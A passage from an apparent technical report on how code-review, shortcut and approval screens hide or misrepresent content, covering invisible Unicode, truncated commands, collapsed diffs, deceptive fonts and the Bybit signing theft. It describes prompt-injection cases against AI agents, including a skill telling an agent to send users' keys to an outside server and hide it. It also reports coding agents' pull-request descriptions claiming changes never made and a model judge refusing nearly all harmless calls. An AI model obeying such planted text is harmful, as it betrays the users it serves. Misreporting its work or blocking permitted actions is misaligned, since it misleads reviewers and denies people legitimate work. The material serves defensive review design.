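The tag characters do not seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Other protections, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99 percent of the messages without relying on the characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that carried most of the mail, said its own checks gave the same result with and without them. Neither finding shows how well simpler filters performed.

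One of Microsoft's defenses takes a picture of the message and extracts the text from it, so that the filter checks the words the recipient sees. This suits phishing, where the visible words do the harm. It would be the wrong method on its own for a skill or an instruction file, because a picture leaves out hidden text. A scanner that protects an agent has to examine the stored text.

### Why deleting them all does not work

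Stripping hidden characters from everything damages legitimate text. Sinhala and Persian letters take the wrong shapes without their joiners and non-joiners. The emoji of a woman at a laptop splits into a woman and a laptop, and the Welsh flag becomes a plain black one. Microsoft's first search rule matched every tag character, so it kept catching legitimate messages that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag.

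Stripping can also create a false display if the reviewer sees the cleaned text but the agent receives the original, as happened in MITRE's example of the file-access prompt.

Filters have a different problem, because the right treatment depends on how the characters are used. Microsoft's rule is "normalize before you match", which means removing invisible characters before searching for suspicious words. This restores "funding", but it would also delete a message hidden in tag characters. VirusTotal therefore advises scanners to remove zero-width characters but to decode tag characters or reject the file. Removing zero-width characters would still have erased the 888 characters in the false security tool, so a scanner should record what it removed and how much. Microsoft also recommends treating any tag characters as a warning sign, since ordinary mail almost never contains them outside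 the three flags.

For human readers, Leroy and Davis recommend an option that makes default ignorable characters visible without disabling them. The marks should take up no space, because an extra symbol between two Persian letters would change how they join. They suggest a thin vertical bar over the text for a non-joiner, the same bar topped with an x for a joiner, and an outline around any character with a variation selector. Windows Notepad marks joiners this way, and Visual Studio Code marks variation selectors.

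Ideally, the mark should not appear where the character has a visible effect that the reader expects. The Sri Lankan variable from Leroy and Davis would have no mark, but a variable called `finland` with a joiner after the f would have one. That mark is useful because Leroy and Davis want case-sensitive languages to treat the name as different from plain `finland`. How much a review screen should show by default is a separate question.

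These distinctions suggest different treatment for each family in code, commands and agent instructions:

| Characters | Leave alone | Reveal | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners and non-joiners | In scripts and emoji that need them | Inside words in Latin letters | Long runs |
| Zero-width spaces | In scripts written without spaces | Everywhere else | In commands and names |
| Variation selectors | After a character they change | After a character they do not change | Long runs |
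| Tag characters | In the three flags | Decoded, so that the reviewer can read any message | Everywhere else |
| Unusual line endings | Where the language recognizes them | As line breaks, with a warning | Where the language does not recognize them |

The rejections would inconvenience ordinary users very little. No writing system needs hundreds of joiners in a row, and shell commands don't need tag characters. A project written entirely in English can be stricter, and curl's rule against non-ASCII characters already excludes nearly everything in the table. For other projects, the tool must take into account which writing system the text uses.

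## Content cut off, collapsed or rendered out of view

Most of the instructions hidden in VirusTotal's agent skills used no unusual characters, so a filter for suspicious characters would miss them. The screen omits part of the text because a field is too narrow, a file is too large to load quickly, or a page shows only some of its source.

If a field shows only the first *n* characters, any two artifacts *a* and *b* that begin with the same *n* characters look the same in it, even if the rest differs (*R(a)* = *R(b)* in the notation of the first section).

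### The Windows shortcut dialog

A Windows shortcut is a file that starts another program. It stores the program's name and its arguments, the text that tells the program what to do. A user who distrusts a shortcut can open its Properties dialog and read both in the Target field.

The Target field of a Windows shortcut can hold tens of thousands of characters, but for years the Properties dialog showed only the first 260 and gave no sign that anything was missing. 0patch, a service that sells its own small fixes for Windows, explains in *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* (2025) that if spaces took up most of the 260 characters, a reader could scroll to the end of the field and still not see the harmful part, even though opening the shortcut ran the whole command.

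In March 2025, Trend Micro's *ZDI-CAN-25373*, named after the security company's working number for the flaw, described nearly 1,000 malicious shortcuts from campaigns going back to 2017. Trend Micro traced some to 11 state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, which mainly wanted to spy or steal data, but it could not confidently attribute hundreds of others. Government bodies were the most frequent targets, with 13 of the 57 entries in Trend Micro's *Targeted sectors in exploitation of ZDI-CAN-25373*. Attacks continued after publication, and in September and October 2025 a group linked to China used such shortcuts against Hungarian and Belgian diplomatic bodies, according to Arctic Wolf research cited by 0patch.

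These are counts of files and targets, so they don't show how many people the dialog fooled. Attackers disguised the shortcuts as documents, and a victim who double-clicked one without opening Properties never saw the incomplete command.

### Microsoft's objection

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, asked Microsoft for a security patch. Microsoft did not consider the flaw severe enough, and about six months of discussion did not change its mind, according to heise online's *Windows*. The initiative then published its report, and the flaw later received the number CVE-2025-9491. The public GCVE record lists it as a flaw in which the user interface misrepresents critical information.

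SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability* gives Microsoft's reasons. Users seldom inspect a file's properties, and Microsoft's antivirus program can recognize the technique. In guidance published on November 1, 2025, Microsoft added that such a shortcut has to arrive inside a ZIP archive, which the user must open, and that Windows warns against opening shortcuts from the internet. Microsoft therefore did not consider the flaw a vulnerability.

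0patch agreed at first because it mistakenly thought that the dialog opened at the wrong end of a long text and that a careful user could scroll back to read the rest. It changed its mind when it found that the field did not contain the rest of the text, so even an IT professional could read everything shown and be wrong about what would run.

That seems the right test. Microsoft's arguments are plausible, but they only address how many people the flaw would harm. Anyone who takes the Windows warning seriously and wants to check the file first will probably open Properties, so the faulty display affected the very users who were being careful.

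### Two ways to repair it

Microsoft changed the Properties dialog anyway, without a security advisory, and it now shows the whole command regardless of length. 0patch noticed this in November 2025 and first attributed it to that month's updates, then corrected itself, saying Microsoft had shipped the change in June and may have enabled it gradually. Some users therefore already had the fix when Microsoft published guidance saying none was needed. As of December 2025, Windows Server 2016, 2019 and 2022 had not received it.

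The command still sits in a one-line field that cannot show even a moderately long command in full, so a user has to drag through it sideways or copy it into a text editor. 0patch doubted that this would save many victims, since anyone cautious enough to check the command would probably not have opened the shortcut.

When a user opens a shortcut from Windows Explorer and its target exceeds 260 characters, 0patch's own patch cuts the command to 260 characters before it runs and warns the user. Explorer has never let people type more than 260 characters into the target field, so a longer target must come from a program. 0patch reasoned that programs may have good reasons to create such shortcuts, but that people do not normally open them by hand.

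Microsoft altered *R* to match *X*, while 0patch altered *X* to match the old *R*. 0patch says its version would have broken all the shortcuts Trend Micro found, but concedes that attackers can write shorter ones. Refusing to run an overlong command would be safer than cutting it, because the first 260 characters of a legitimate command may do something its author never intended.

After both repairs, some shortcuts could still display one target and run another. The researcher Wietze Beukema showed this in February 2026, and Microsoft again declined to call it a vulnerability, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify*.

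### A command without its arguments

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar fault in its dialog for installing MCP servers, the programs that give an agent new tools. A link on a web page could open this dialog. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, the dialog showed the command the installation would run but not its arguments. A user who examined the dialog and accepted it therefore ran the command with arguments the dialog had not shown.

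A reviewer can learn little from a command's name alone. Depending on its arguments, `python` can print its version number or run a script that deletes the user's files. The dialog had no place to show the arguments, so even a careful reader could be misled about a short command.

Cursor fixed this flaw in version 1.3, and the vulnerability record appeared on August 1, 2025. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation, as MITRE's *CVE-2025-54133* shows. GitHub scored the flaw 5.3 out of 10, counting only a limited loss of confidentiality, although an attacker could run any command according to NVD's description. The shortcut flaw scored 7.0 on an older version of the scale, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

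Utevsky reported in *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (July 2026) that even after the arguments were added to the dialog, its one-line box could still leave part of a long command out of view. Utevsky recommended wrapping the text or stating its length next to a control that shows the full command.

According to SC Media and SecurityBrief Asia, Google also changed its terminal coding agent, Gemini CLI, to show users commands that earlier versions could run unseen and to ask for approval. The change came in version 0.1.14, released on July 25, 2025.

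### Collapsed and missing changes in a diff

Review sites leave out some text on purpose because browsers have trouble displaying very large diffs. They collapse some files, which the reviewer can open with one click. If a change exceeds the site's upper limit, the reviewer has to download it to see all of it.

| Site | Collapsed or loaded on request | Upper limits of the display |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Changes to one file beyond 400 lines or 20 KB | 20,000 lines or 500 KB in one file; 20,000 lines, 1 MB or 300 files in all |
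| GitLab, default settings | Files, once the diff reaches a tenth of any upper limit | 50,000 lines, 200 KB or 1,000 files in all |
| Bitbucket | | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB in one file; 8,000 lines or 200 files in all |

The figures come from GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. GitLab's figures apply to self-hosted copies, where administrators can change the limits. By default, GitLab starts collapsing files at 5,000 lines, 100 files or 20 KB. The 20 KB limit is easy to reach, since it is only 500 lines of 40 characters.

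Besides large files, GitHub collapses files generated by a program, such as compressed stylesheets, because reviewers normally read the original source instead. A project can change which files count as generated by editing its `.gitattributes` settings file. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* describes a similar setting.

This is convenient, but it makes the display depend on a file in the project under review. Anyone whose edit to that file is accepted can change what later reviewers see by default, so even a small edit to it deserves as much attention as a change to the code. Generated files also need review, since the attack on event-stream came through its compressed version.

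Some projects have reversed the default. In a copy of a Go project that Chromium hosts, a settings file turns off the hiding for two groups of generated files. According to a comment in the file, the generator also rewrites comments and code examples in the documentation, and people must review these changes because they may be wrong. The stated reason is ordinary error, but a collapsed file can hide an attack just as well.

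### Documents with more in the source than on the page

A formatted view of a document also leaves out some text by design, such as the HTML comments in VirusTotal's skills. Word-processor documents can hide text too, with formatting that makes it very hard to notice. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a document that looked like a company's meeting policy also contained 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT that a person was unlikely to see but the model would read.

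Reviewers can avoid this problem in text files by reading the source. On GitHub, a button marked Raw opens the unformatted version of a Markdown file, the simple markup format used for most skills and project descriptions. GitHub shows a formatted preview by default, so reviewers have to know that the two can differ.

Raw source is much less useful for a word-processor file, because few people could read the text among all the layout instructions. A plain-text copy of everything in the document would serve the reviewer better, since it would show the 300 words at the same size as the meeting policy. The agent should then receive the same copy that the reviewer approved.

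### Fonts that draw a different letter

In the policy document, the machine received more text than the person saw. A web page can also do the reverse and show the person words that are not in the stored text, because a font's designer can give a code point any shape.

The security company LayerX demonstrated the effect with a page whose stored text was mostly fan fiction about a video game. But visitors saw instructions to type a command that would have given an attacker control of their computer. In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None detected the instructions, and all answered that the page posed no security concern.

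These assistants fetched the page's text without rendering the page, so they judged the fan fiction. The browser worked as designed. The visible words were dangerous because a person would type them in, whereas in most of the cases so far a program acted on the stored text.

LayerX reported the result to seven companies. Five closed the report within three days, mostly because their flaw-reporting programs exclude attacks that depend on persuading a user. Google first gave it high priority but closed it in January 2026, also because the scenario relied too much on social engineering. By LayerX's account, only Microsoft fully addressed the problem. By contrast, Microsoft had rejected the shortcut flaw partly because the user had to take part.

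The companies have a point that no one broke into their systems or took control of a model. But the user had asked for a safety check, and the assistant vouched for the page without seeing it as the user did. LayerX recommends that an assistant render the page, extract the visible words and compare them with the stored text. If it cannot, it should not say that the page is safe. The comparison would have to allow for some differences, because ordinary pages also contain hidden text, such as the contents of closed menus.

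One test page cannot show how common the problem is, and the assistants may have changed since. The trick also works only if the artifact supplies its own font. Web pages and PDF files can do this, but a review site normally displays code in a font chosen by the site or the reader.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises users to paste the exact command they plan to run into the assistant instead of asking about the page. If the page used a deceptive font, the pasted text would be the stored characters, which look like gibberish, and that mismatch is a good reason to stop. Someone who retypes the visible command should give the assistant that version, since it is what would run.

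### Saying that something is missing

A screen that leaves out content should at least indicate how much is missing. A note such as "31,740 more characters" beside the Target field would have exposed the padded shortcuts at once, because people expect a shortcut's target to be short. The program that draws the dialog must count the characters from the stored text, because a description supplied with the artifact could give a false number.

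Review sites already tell reviewers about some of the content they leave out. GitHub lists up to 250 commits in a comparison and shows a notice when there are more. According to GitLab's documentation, GitLab displays "Some changes are not shown" above a partly collapsed change. Bitbucket was less clear in a case described in Atlassian's *Increase Limits for viewing content and diffs*. A customer saw only "Something went wrong" for a diff over the limit and asked for the real reason. A reviewer who sees that message may think the site has a fault and approve the change based on what did load.

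Such notes become less effective when they appear all the time. In GitLab's *Configurable appearance of "large files" warning messages*, a user asks for a way to turn off the banners because they take up a lot of space, with one at the top of the page and another for every generated file. The complaint is fair, and a single line next to the approval button stating the number of hidden files and lines would take up less space and appear when the reviewer needs it.

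A stricter screen would disable the approve button until the reviewer had opened every collapsed part. This ensures that the text was on the screen at some point, but a reviewer in a hurry will soon learn to open everything and scroll to the bottom without reading it. It also cannot work for changes above a site's display limit, because there is nothing to open. For those changes, the site should refuse approval through the web page, or at least ask the reviewer to confirm that they have read the change elsewhere.

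### Fitting long text on the screen

Wrapping long lines removes the need to scroll sideways, and for most commands it is enough. A 260-character command, for example, fits on four 80-character lines. Wrapping would also expose code that an author has indented past the edge of the window, one of the tricks on Wheeler's list, although reformatting the code before review exposes it more thoroughly.

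Wrapping long lines turns padding into empty space, which can still push the rest of the text below the edge of the window. The display can replace a long run of spaces or blank lines with a visible marker that gives its length, such as "733 blank lines". It should leave the artifact itself unchanged, because deleting spaces might alter what runs.

Another common compromise is to show the start and end of a long value and omit the middle. 0patch had already recognized that if a dialog shows only one end, an attacker can put the harmful part at the other. When it shows both ends, the attacker can still use the middle. In a command of 32,000 characters, roughly the most that a shortcut can hold, 130 characters from each end are less than 1 percent of the text. The method is still useful against crude padding. For example, it would have revealed the instruction at the end of the health-statistics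 skill.

### Too much to read

Displaying every character solves the problem only if the reviewer can read them all. The 32,000-character command would fill 400 wrapped lines, or ten screens, and a reviewer is unlikely to read all of that in a dialog that interrupts other work. A diff at GitHub's limit of 20,000 lines would take more than 11 hours to read at two seconds a line, which is hardly enough time to understand a line of code. An attacker can therefore leave malicious code in plain view and rely on the length of the command or diff to keep reviewers from finding it.

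A display cannot fix this, so the remaining option is to limit how much a person may approve at once. Atlassian advises keeping pull requests manageable, partly by excluding files from the review. For security, that helps only if someone checks the excluded files another way. Splitting a large change into parts that each make sense alone is better.

0patch's reasoning about shortcuts suggests that the dialog should not show the usual "allow" button for a command much longer than a person would type. It can instead decline the command and ask the agent to save the script as a file, which the user can read in an editor with line numbers and a search function.

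## What a code review screen should show

Most remedies so far deal with one trick at a time, but a reviewer has a single screen and limited time. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) cites data from more than 250,000 developers, who spent 52 minutes a day writing code and 41 minutes reviewing and understanding code changes. Coding agents increase the amount of code to review. A screen that marks every oddity with the same emphasis wastes the reviewer's time, so its designer has to choose what to show by default, what to flag and what to refuse.

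### Levels for showing hidden characters

In an April 2023 draft of the Unicode source code standard, Leroy and Davis suggested four levels at which an editor could reveal hidden characters:

| Level | Spaces and tabs | Default ignorable characters |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Visible | Visible everywhere |
| S2 | Not visible | Visible everywhere except in comments |
| S3 | Not visible | Visible only in strings |
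| S4 | Not visible | Not visible |

S3 hides the harmless marks that conversion to plain text adds, but still shows marks inside strings, which can change what a program does. S2 leaves direction controls in comments unlabeled, so people who write comments in Persian, Hebrew or Arabic don't see a label on every control they need. Leroy and Davis considered this safe because comments do not run, provided the editor correctly shows where each comment ends.

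S2 and S3 therefore suit writing but not review in a project where agents work, because an agent also reads the comments and may follow an instruction hidden in one. S3 also leaves invisible characters in names unmarked, so the variable `finland` would look normal with an invisible joiner after the f. S1 reveals invisible characters in both comments and names, but it also puts a symbol in every ordinary space. The best combination for a reviewer, which is not among the four, would mark invisible characters everywhere and leave single spaces unmarked.

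In the published standard, Leroy and Davis recommend independent options instead of levels, which should make such a combination possible. They suggest showing direction marks as small arrows and the stronger controls as abbreviations such as RLE, because code point numbers, which GitHub and Bitbucket use, are hard to read.

GitHub's warnings about direction controls and hidden text apply to a whole file. Both *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (GitHub, 2021) and GitHub's later announcement (2025) tell the reviewer to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code. Marking the characters in the diff would save the reviewer that step.

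Review tools may also get clearer grounds for flagging characters. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that Unicode define a "misplaced" default ignorable character. Under their proposal, long runs of variation selectors like those in GlassWorm would violate the standard, and a tool could reject them without affecting correct text.

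### Comparing lines or structure

GitHub's diff, like most others, compares two versions of a file line by line. It uses the Myers algorithm, which looks for the smallest set of deleted and added lines that turns one version into the other. Moved code therefore appears twice, as a deletion and as an addition. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Python formatter Black. A developer moved a three-line block under one condition and copied it under another, and the diff shows four deleted lines and 13 added ones.

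A structural diff parses both versions of the code into syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together, and compares the trees. It can report that a function moved or that one argument changed. It should also resist some deceptive displays, because it compares the parsed code instead of the text on the screen. If a change puts a permission check inside a comment, the new tree won't contain the check, even if the editor makes it look like active code. This works only if the diff tool parses the code the same way as the real compiler, for example in how it handles line endings. Lookalike letters are still as hard to see as in a line diff.

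Structural diffs have often been inaccurate. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a study in which three leading tools matched old code to new code wrongly in 20 to 36 percent of file revisions. In one of their examples, a programmer had replaced two copies of a passage with one new function. The tool could match each piece of code only once, so it paired the second copy with unrelated new code. Developers of these tools usually aim for the shortest list of edits, but Alikhanifard and Tsantalis show that a shorter list can mislead the reviewer. Their own tool did considerably better on a benchmark of 988 commits, partly because it uses rules specific to the programming language, which also make it harder to extend to other languages.

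A line diff works on any text file, even one with a syntax error. Lu and colleagues built a line-based tool that keeps this advantage and also recognizes moved and copied blocks. On 2,997 real changes, its lists of edits were on average at least 28 percent shorter than those of other line-based tools. In a test with known answers, it correctly identified 95.3 percent of individual edits, but only 82.4 percent of its lists were entirely correct.

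*RAID* (2021) describes a three-month trial in which eight professional developers used a tool that adds information to GitHub's diff about refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. The median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved code, and from 113 to 55 for code extracted into a new function.

Fewer lines take less time to read, but the trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes. An attacker could also hide an edit inside a moved block that the tool then folds away, so the screen should fold only blocks that moved unchanged. Lu and colleagues' tool can report a move separately from the edits inside the block, which this rule requires. Because even the better tools make mistakes, the line diff of the stored text should remain the main view, with structural information as notes beside it.

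### Reformatting before review

Wheeler's remedy for misleading layout is to reformat the code with a pretty-printer, which puts each statement on its own line and makes the indentation match the program's structure.

A pretty-printer does not change names, strings or the wording of comments, so it does not remove lookalikes or hidden instructions. It also does not correct logic. Wheeler sorted 25 voting programs by method, and reformatting would probably have helped with only the two that hid live code in a comment.

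Python limits the method further, because indentation is part of the program. Moving a line four spaces to the left can take it out of an `if`, so that it runs whether or not the condition holds, and a diff that ignores white space would not show the change. Pretty Diff, a tool that reformats and compares code, can ignore differences in both white space and comments. This makes changes in logic easier to spot, but a reviewer who relied on it would miss a new comment addressed to an agent.

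A review tool that reformats code has to format the old and new versions with the same settings before comparing them. If it reformats only the new version, nearly every line may appear to have changed. The settings should come from the project as it stood before the change, or the author of the change could influence how reviewers see it. A simpler policy is to accept only code already in the standard format, so that the reviewer reads the same text that the project stores.

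### Where automatic checks belong

Automatic checks can run in the editor, across the whole repository, before a merge (when a change joins the project) or during the build. Each place offers different information:

| Place | What is available only there | What a check there misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The font in use, and an author who can correct a slip at once | Changes by people or agents that do not use that editor |
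| Repository scan | Every stored file, including those that no current change touches | The purpose of a particular change |
| Merge check | The old version, the new version and the description together | Faults that were already in the project |
| Build | The library functions that names refer to, and the output of code generators | Comments, instruction files and other text that the compiler ignores |

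A project can automatically scan every file in its repository whenever someone proposes a change, as curl does. curl's check looks for unexpected characters and tests whether all the text is valid UTF-8. The UTF-8 test is useful because two tools could display the same invalid bytes differently.

Contributors can switch off a check in their own editor, so the project also has to enforce security rules before the merge. The merge check must use the project's existing rules, because a proposed change could otherwise relax the rule that would have blocked it.

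An unusual letter needs only a warning, not a refusal, because there may be a good reason for it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that a warning like Gitea's would make him fetch the code and investigate before accepting it.

### Files that agents obey

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes four kinds of files that affect coding agents and their editors. Some run commands, some give the agent instructions, some connect it to tools and servers, and some extend the editor. A review screen usually displays these files like any other text.

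In one example, a folder presented as a coding challenge contained a task file that the editor reads when someone opens the folder. The file's commands led to the download and execution of code from the internet. A merge check would be too late for a reviewer who had already opened the proposed version in an editor. A reviewer who follows GitHub's advice to inspect suspicious text in Visual Studio Code should therefore open only the file in question, without opening or trusting the whole project.

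In another example, a skill told the agent to send the user's access keys to an outside server as "maintenance" and not to mention it. The file had been active for nearly two months without any security product detecting it. Two settings files made Claude Code send its requests to a third-party server instead of to Anthropic, which could expose prompts, source code and passwords. They also turned off error reports and cost warnings.

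In Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra's description, everything in the skill and the settings files was visible. A person could read every word and still approve them, because an instruction looks like documentation and a server address looks like routine configuration. The screen should label a skill as text that agents will follow and show its full source. For a settings file, it should state the effect of each changed line, such as "the agent will send its requests to a different company".

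Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organizations define which agent files a repository may contain and require an automated review before each merge. They also recommend analyzing the files with AI, a service that their employer, Google, sells. Their examples show that this analysis can find files that ordinary scanners miss, but not how often it raises false alarms.

### AI-written descriptions

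Many reviewers start by reading the description of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval on a hosting site). An agent that writes the code usually writes the description too. The description is in effect a second display of the change, and it can be wrong even if the diff is accurate.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. In 406 of them, or 1.7 percent, the description clearly did not match the change. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. All the pull requests date from before 2026, so today's agents may do better or worse.

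The researchers used a score that combines three signals: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the types of files it mentions really changed, and whether its wording fits the task. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labeled by hand, about a quarter of the score's alarms were false, and it missed 45 percent of the real mismatches, so the true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat above 1.7 percent. The score also ignores what the code does, so a carefully written false description could pass.

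Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4 percent, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0 percent it understated the scope. Understatement is the more obvious danger because the unmentioned changes will run, but a false claim about a safety check can be just as harmful because the reviewer relies on a check that does not exist.

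Maintainers accepted only 28.3 percent of the badly described pull requests, compared with 80.0 percent of the others. This suggests that reviewers notice the problem, but most of the difference comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 badly described pull requests and had only 3.4 percent of those accepted. Some of Copilot's may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The study's figures imply that maintainers accepted 107 of the other four agents' 172 badly described pull requests, or 62 percent, compared with about 82 percent of those agents' other pull requests. A poor description often does not prevent approval, although the code in those cases may have been good.

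Other studies are more favorable to agents. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' messages for individual commits scored slightly higher than people's for similarity in meaning (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally coherent with their edits.

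But high average similarity does not help much in finding the rare bad description. Gong and colleagues also tried a language model that measures similarity in meaning. It flagged 60 percent of all pull requests, and in the hand-labeled sample only about 8 percent of its flags were correct.

An ordinary program can check parts of an agent's description of a change. It can list the changed files, new dependencies and new web addresses, and flag any that the description leaves out. The screen should put this list next to the description so that the reviewer can compare them. Agents seem to describe single commits better than whole changes, so it also makes sense to show each commit's message beside its own diff.

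### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read the stored text directly, including collapsed files, and does not tire during a long diff. Unlike a character filter, it can notice when a settings change is unrelated to the stated task. But it should not replace the tools that compute the facts, because Lu and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at producing diffs and too slow to be practical.

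In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich and colleagues gave a small local model the final decision on an agent's proposed tool calls. The model blocked every attack but also refused 118 of 120 harmless calls. Fixed rules blocked 93.9 percent of the attacks and refused no harmless calls. When the model only gave advice and the fixed rules made the final decision, the system blocked every attack without refusing harmless calls. The researchers wrote both the rules and the test cases, and a larger model would probably have judged much better, so the exact numbers matter less than how the work was divided between the model and the rules.

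A proposed change can also contain text meant to influence the AI reviewer. VirusTotal's false security tool, for example, included a note to scanners that the file was safe. Human reviewers should give the AI's approval little weight, because a mistaken "looks safe" may persuade them not to read the code. The AI's objections are more useful because a person can check each one against the lines it refers to, and dismissing a false one takes a few minutes.

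### A pull request with three files

Suppose an agent is asked to fix how a program reads dates. It changes 14 lines of Python, one line in its own settings file and 6,000 lines in a generated file of time zones. It describes the change as "Fix date parsing and refresh time zone data". A typical review site would collapse the generated file, so the reviewer would see 15 of the 6,015 changed lines.

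A better screen would begin with those totals and a note that the description does not mention the settings file. It would then treat each file differently:

| File | Show | Flag | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | A line diff in the project's standard format, with invisible characters marked | Lookalike names, and edits inside moved blocks | Direction controls that affect text outside their comment or string, and invalid UTF-8 |
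| Agent settings | The full old and new values, and what the setting controls | Any change, with extra emphasis because the description omits it | Approval as part of the date fix |
| Generated time zones | The file's size, its source and the result of regenerating it | Every line that differs from the regenerated copy | Approval while any difference remains unexplained |

The Python file needs an ordinary careful reading. The screen cannot show whether the new date rule is correct, but 14 lines are few enough for a person to work that out.

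The changed setting gives the agent a new server address. The change may be legitimate, for example if the company has just set up its own server, but it has nothing to do with dates. The screen should display a request to move it to a separate pull request, which someone responsible for the agent's configuration can approve.

The generated file is too long to read closely, but the build can run the generator on the time zone data and compare the result with the proposed file. If they match, the reviewer only has to check where the data came from. The generator must be the version the project already uses, because a modified one could reproduce its own malicious output. If the agent has changed the generator, someone needs to review that change first.

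## Approval dialogs that show the real action

An approval dialog is usually part of the agent whose action needs approval, whereas a code review site is usually independent of whoever proposed the change. The agent often writes the text that the user reads before clicking "allow", so if someone has misled the agent, its description can be as wrong as its action. Electronic signatures and online banking had the same weakness long before agents existed, and the 2026 proposals use remedies developed for them.

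### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a number computed from a secret key and a document's stored bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The signature does not prove what the signer's screen displayed. If a program displays a $100 contract but passes a $10,000 contract to the signing software, the result is a valid signature on the $10,000 contract.

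"What you see is what you sign" means that the signer's display must match the content the signature covers. Most of the tricks in earlier sections relied on unusual text shown by an uncompromised renderer. Here an attacker may control the renderer, so *R(a)* can be any picture, and cleaning up the text does not help.

The traditional remedy is a trusted path, a channel between the user and a trusted component that untrusted software cannot use to display information or give approval. A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, has its own screen and buttons. Its secure chip sends transaction details directly to that screen, so malware on the computer cannot alter them between the chip and the screen. Some banks give customers similar devices.

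European payment rules require dynamic linking for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the approval code must depend on both, and a change to either must make the code invalid. An ordinary six-digit login code isn't linked to these details, so it would approve any payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies dynamic linking to agents.

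A button without a screen is not enough either. A security key, the small device many people use to log in, signs a request when its owner touches it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, point out that the touch shows the person agreed, but not what they agreed to.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer out of the exchange's offline reserve. The exchange lost about $1.46 billion, the largest recorded cryptocurrency theft at the time. Bybit managed the reserve through Safe{Wallet}, a service that released the funds only after at least three people had signed.

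Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens for Amazon's cloud, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The forensics company Sygnia reported that they then injected a script aimed at Bybit's wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The attackers therefore did not have to steal the signers' keys. Bybit said that Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, found no sign that its own systems were compromised. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

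The altered page worked normally for Safe's other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the page's behavior from a public copy of its script. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the script substituted a different transaction during signing and then restored the original. They conclude that the page showed every signer the intended transfer, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* gives the same account. The signatures actually authorized replacing the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, which allowed them to withdraw everything.

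The signers also had hardware wallets, made by Ledger. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to the Ledger, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The devices therefore received the real transaction, over a path that the altered page did not control. It is less certain what their screens displayed. Rivas and colleagues worked from examples on other wallets, not from records of Bybit's devices, and describe two possibilities:

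| Type of device | What the signer could read | What could have revealed the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Supports structured messages (Ethereum's EIP-712 standard) | The destination, the type of operation and a long data value | A different destination, and operation type 1 instead of 0 |
| Does not support them | No readable version of the transaction | Only a comparison of its hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with one computed elsewhere |

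Blind signing is approving data that a device cannot display in readable form. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* called it the final failure at Bybit. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis said the signers had not verified the full details on the device.

That criticism is fair, but even a signer with the better kind of device would have had trouble spotting the problem. Operation type 1 makes the wallet run another program's code with the wallet's own authority. Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of that type in January, so the number alone would not necessarily have caused alarm. The data value looked like an ordinary token transfer, and EIP-712 gives the device no way to explain an operation packed inside another one. The signer would have had to notice a change in strings of letters and digits that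 few people can read.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes the checks that users must make for every transaction when blind signing. They have to check the data on the main computer, compare its hash with the one on the hardware wallet, and then repeat the check on a separate computer. Trail of Bits calls this an impossible burden and recommends EIP-7730, a newer standard for making device displays readable.

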